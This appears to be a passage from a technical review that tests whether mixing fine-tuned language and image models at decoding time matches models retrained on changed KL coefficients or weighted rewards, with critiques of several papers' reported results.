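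In image captioning, one study traced most of the improvement to the plausibility constraint, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding. Captions scored as well or better when the subtracted term was replaced with random noise of similar size and the constraint was kept. A test of negative weights therefore needs a control that keeps the constraint and drops the subtraction.

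## How trained models compare with the formula

A test of the mixture formula should compare the mixture with a model retrained on the weighted sum of rewards, using the same reference model and the same β. It should measure both average reward and KL divergence from the reference model, because the exact mixture maximizes average reward minus β times the divergence. If the mixture has a higher average reward than the retrained model, the reason may simply be that it diverges further from the reference model.

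The retrained model is also an approximation. By the loss identity, no policy can score above the exact optimum, so if a mixture beats the retrained model on the full objective, retraining did not reach the optimum. If the two score the same, both may have missed the optimum by the same amount.

Measuring the KL divergence from the reference model takes little compute, because a token-level sampler already computes the normalized probability of every token it draws. Averaging the log-ratio to the reference model over the sampler's responses gives the divergence. Liu et al., Shi et al. and Manujith et al. compared mixtures with retrained models on rewards or judges' preferences, but did not report the divergence.

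### Imitating other KL coefficients

In 2024, Liu and colleagues ran experiments on small models from the T5 family. They trained one model at β = 0.1, applied DeRa's formula to imitate training at β/λ, and trained a separate model at each value of β/λ as a control.

The first reward depended only on length, and was 0 for summaries with a length between 40 and 50 and −1 for all others. The mixtures and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar distributions of lengths. The similar distributions are stronger evidence that the policies match, since very different policies can have the same average reward. With PaLM 2 as the judge, summaries from both kinds of model got worse as the length reward rose, so the mixtures also reproduced the over-optimization.

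The exact optimal policy for this reward multiplies the reference model's odds of producing a summary in the right range by exp(λ/β), or about 22,000 at λ = 1. Even if only 1% of the reference model's summaries were in range, 99.6% of the optimal policy's would be. Liu and colleagues compared the mixtures only with retrained models, so this test measures how well the two agree, not how close either came to the optimum.

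The second test used Reddit posts and a learned reward, with λ from 0.5 to 10. PaLM 2 compared summaries of 1,000 posts. Mixtures and retrained models had very similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and both did better with a weaker penalty than with the original. When the test was repeated with DPO, the mixtures' results suggested that a stronger penalty would work better.

Mixtures matched retrained models less closely on a second measure, pairwise accuracy. This is how often a model assigns a higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. The mixtures and retrained models agreed at small λ, but the gap grew as λ rose. Pairwise accuracy uses the models' probabilities for fixed texts, so it can reveal differences that a judge of sampled summaries would miss.

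At high λ, the text broke down. With the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr, words ran together at λ = 10. When PaLM 2 rewrote lists of arguments as prose, it invented content at very low λ and stayed faithful to the lists at λ = 2. At λ = 5, it copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters. These demonstrations did not include retrained models for comparison, so the problem could come from the mixing or from the weak penalty that it imitates.

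Mixing magnifies errors at such weights. At λ = 10 the exponents are 10 and −9, so independent errors of equal size in the two models' log-probabilities grow by a factor of √(10² + 9²), or about 13. Liu and colleagues also stored the Zephyr models' parameters at four-bit precision, which adds errors to the log-probabilities.

Within a moderate range, the formula was a useful guide to retraining. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversational answers from 1 to 10, the Zephyr mixture at λ = 0.5 scored nearly as well as the original model, trained at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues then retrained Zephyr at β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of the reference model's mathematical ability.

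### Combining several rewards

Also in 2024, Shi and colleagues tested sums of rewards. They used PPO to train a version of Llama-2-7B for each reward, then compared three policies for a given weighting: the geometric mixture of these models, a model with their averaged parameters, and a model retrained on the weighted sum of the rewards.

On Reddit summaries, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, the mixtures generally achieved better combinations of the two rewards than either alternative. Exact mixtures could not beat exact retraining on the full objective, so either the retrained models, trained for only 100 batches, fell short of their optimum, or the mixtures moved further from the reference model.

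The second task was to act as a helpful assistant, with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The mixtures clearly beat parameter averaging on every pair of rewards, but retraining beat the mixtures when the pair was harmlessness and humor. Those two objectives conflict least, since training for either one gave a positive score on the other. Token-level normalization distorts a mixture most where the models disagree, so it is unlikely to explain why retraining did better here, and inexact training is a more plausible cause.

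With equal weights on all three rewards, the results were as follows. The last column is the plain average of the three rewards.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Trained for humor | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Geometric mixture | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
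| Averaged parameters | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Shi and colleagues describe the mixture's lead over parameter averaging as a 12.8% overall improvement. The lead is 0.05, and the percentage depends on where zero falls on each reward's scale. If every reward were one point higher, the same lead would be 3.6%. The mixture also scored higher than averaging at six of the nine other weightings that combined all three rewards. Averaging scored higher at the remaining three, which all put a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness.

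The humor model alone has a higher average reward than either combination. At all ten weightings, some single-objective model has a higher weighted reward than both the mixture and the averaged model. This is consistent with the formula, because the mixture may be much closer to the reference model. For the mixture to be the better policy at equal weights, the humor model's KL divergence would have to exceed the mixture's by at least 0.22/β, or 2.2 nats at β = 0.1.

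Shi and colleagues give example responses instead of measuring the divergence from the reference model, which they say they cannot measure directly because their method yields no policy to sample from. But they decoded greedily, which gives one response y to each prompt x, so the divergence is −log π_ref(y|x), which takes one pass through the reference model to compute.

Rewards measured with greedy decoding are also a poor test of the formula, which describes a whole distribution. In the running example with equal weights, always giving the most probable response yields a reward of 1.099, while sampling from the mixture yields 1.171 on average because it sometimes produces C.

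In a third experiment, which used DPO to train versions of Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and safety, the mixtures did slightly worse than retraining. Shi and colleagues also moved the weights on helpfulness and safety from (1, 0) to (5, −4), keeping their sum at one. With exact policies, such a shift can never narrow the gap between the two average rewards. The measured gap widened from 15.5 to 22.5 and then stayed level at 22.4. This is only rough support for the formula, because the test used just 200 prompts and separate reward models as scorers, but it does extend to negative weights.

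The last experiment combined a coding model with two larger chat models and did not include a retrained model as a control. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mixture solved 45.1% of coding problems, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone, and also did better on mathematics (44% against 33%). With nearly equal weights, it solved only 22.0% of coding problems, fewer than any of the three models solved alone.

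### How loose the error bound is

Shi and colleagues' error bound is 2β exp(C) L in units of reward, where L is the largest error in any log-probability and C is an upper limit on the divergence from the reference model to each policy. The bound gives little indication of how well these mixtures should perform.

Both L and C grow with the length of the response. If each token adds an error of 0.01 nats and a divergence of 0.05 nats, a response of 200 tokens, the limit in the safety experiment, has L = 2 and C = 10. exp(C) is then about 22,000, although Shi and colleagues suggest treating C as a small constant. The next table gives the loss at β = 0.1 from their bound, from the two tighter bounds derived earlier, and for errors that vary independently from token to token.

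| Estimate | Formula | Loss in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' bound | 2β exp(C) L | 8,800 |
| Linear bound without exp(C) | 2βL | 0.4 |
| Quadratic bound | βL²/2 | 0.2 |
| Independent errors | β/2 × variance | 0.001 |

In the last row, the total error has a variance of 200 × 0.01² = 0.02. The bounds are much larger because L describes the worst response, in which all 200 errors have the same sign, and such a response is extremely rare. Real errors are not independent and not always this small, so the last row does not predict the error of a trained model. The bounds also assume exact sampling from the whole-response mixture and leave out the effect of token-level normalization.

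### Tests on newer language models

Results that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025 allow a comparison between the formula and retraining on newer models, although they do not make it themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO at β = 0.01 and applied DeRa's formula at λ = 2, which approximates training at β = 0.005. In a separate test of training settings, they ran DPO at β = 0.005. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, as judged by a larger Qwen model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length.

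| Model | β | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 25.2 | 45.5 |
| Mixture at λ = 2 | 0.005, imitated | 36.5 | 58.0 |
| DPO, retrained | 0.005 | 26.9 | 46.7 |

The mixture did much better than the retrained model, which means it failed to imitate that model. Halving β doubles every log-ratio in the formula but barely changed the trained model, probably because one pass through the data ends long before DPO reaches its optimum. The learning rate mattered far more than β. Raising it tenfold lowered the AlpacaEval 2 results to 12.1% at β = 0.01 and 6.1% at β = 0.005.

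The mixture did not help every model. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 result for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.2% to 28.6%, but lowered the result for two smaller models to 4.5%, well below DPO alone. The published table gives the same pair of AlpacaEval 2 figures for both smaller models' mixtures, so at least one pair may be a copying error.

Zhu and colleagues' training-time method, in which a student learns to imitate the mixture, allows another check. After one round at λ = 2, they replaced the trained model with the student and repeated the procedure. If the imitation were perfect, two rounds would equal one round at λ = 4, and three rounds would equal one at λ = 8. The table shows accuracy on two sets of math problems and the reduction in response length relative to the reference model.

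| Training | Equivalent λ | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Fewer tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round at λ = 2 | 2 | 37.5 | 85.0 | 42.1 |
| One round at λ = 5 | 5 | 31.3 | 84.0 | 47.8 |
| One round at λ = 10 | 10 | 29.6 | 81.6 | 50.8 |
| Two rounds at λ = 2 | 4 | 29.2 | 81.4 | 54.6 |
| Three rounds at λ = 2 | 8 | 14.6 | 75.9 | 60.5 |

The result of two rounds should fall between the first two rows, but two rounds shortened the responses more than a single round at λ = 10 did. Token-level normalization cannot explain this, because the rule for combining rounds also holds exactly for next-token probabilities, so the students must have missed their targets. Perhaps 200 training steps were too few to reach a distant target in one round.

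### Tests on image generators

Manujith and colleagues made the most systematic comparison with retraining. They aligned the image generator SDXL separately at six KL coefficients and used each version to approximate the others. The next table shows the results starting from the version trained at β = 2,000. PickScore, a learned measure of which images people prefer, is averaged over 500 prompts.

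| Target β | λ | PickScore, retrained | PickScore, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.2313 | 0.2313 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |

Across all pairs with λ below 1, the average error was 0.00036, which Manujith and colleagues report as 0.15% of the average score. That percentage is less impressive than it looks, because retraining hardly changes the score between β = 1,000 and β = 10,000. For the last three rows, guessing that the score stays at 0.2313 gives an average error of about 0.00027, compared with 0.00023 for the mixture. At λ = 2, that guess is much more accurate than the mixture.

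Mixtures that start from β = 500 are a harder test because that model had over-optimized its reward and scored at least 0.0035 below the others. No mixture with λ below 1 was off by more than 0.0011, so these mixtures recovered at least two thirds of the difference. Manujith and colleagues warn that a mixture's images can look different from the retrained model's even when the scores match closely.

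In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for different weightings of rewards for aesthetic quality and faithfulness to the prompt. They treated the retrained models as an upper limit on performance. Their blends of models each trained on a single reward came close to that limit and clearly outperformed parameter averaging.

Their derivation explains why a gap is expected. At each denoising step, the exact optimum depends on the logarithm of the expected value of exp(r/β) for the finished image. This logarithm is not linear in the reward, so the terms for separate rewards do not add up to the term for their sum. Cheng and colleagues replace the logarithm with the expected value of r/β, which is linear. In the running example, this would change the helpfulness value of the token shared by A and B from log 5 to log 3.

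Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, argue that the approximation errors of both earlier methods are hard to quantify, and they change the training objective to avoid them. At each step, the new objective is the expected reward if the reference model finished the image, minus a KL penalty for that step. Because the reference model is fixed, the expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their expected values, so mixing the trained models at every step is exactly optimal for the weighted sum under the new objective.

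In the running example, training for helpfulness in this way at the token level gives (0.675, 0.075, 0.250), which scores 0.022 below π_1 on the original objective. Mixing this policy equally with the corresponding brevity policy, token by token, gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). That happens to be the exact whole-response optimum because A and B have the same weighted reward. In experiments with Stable Diffusion, Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods that combine models during denoising. The guarantee holds only for models trained on the step-level objective, not for models already aligned in the usual way.
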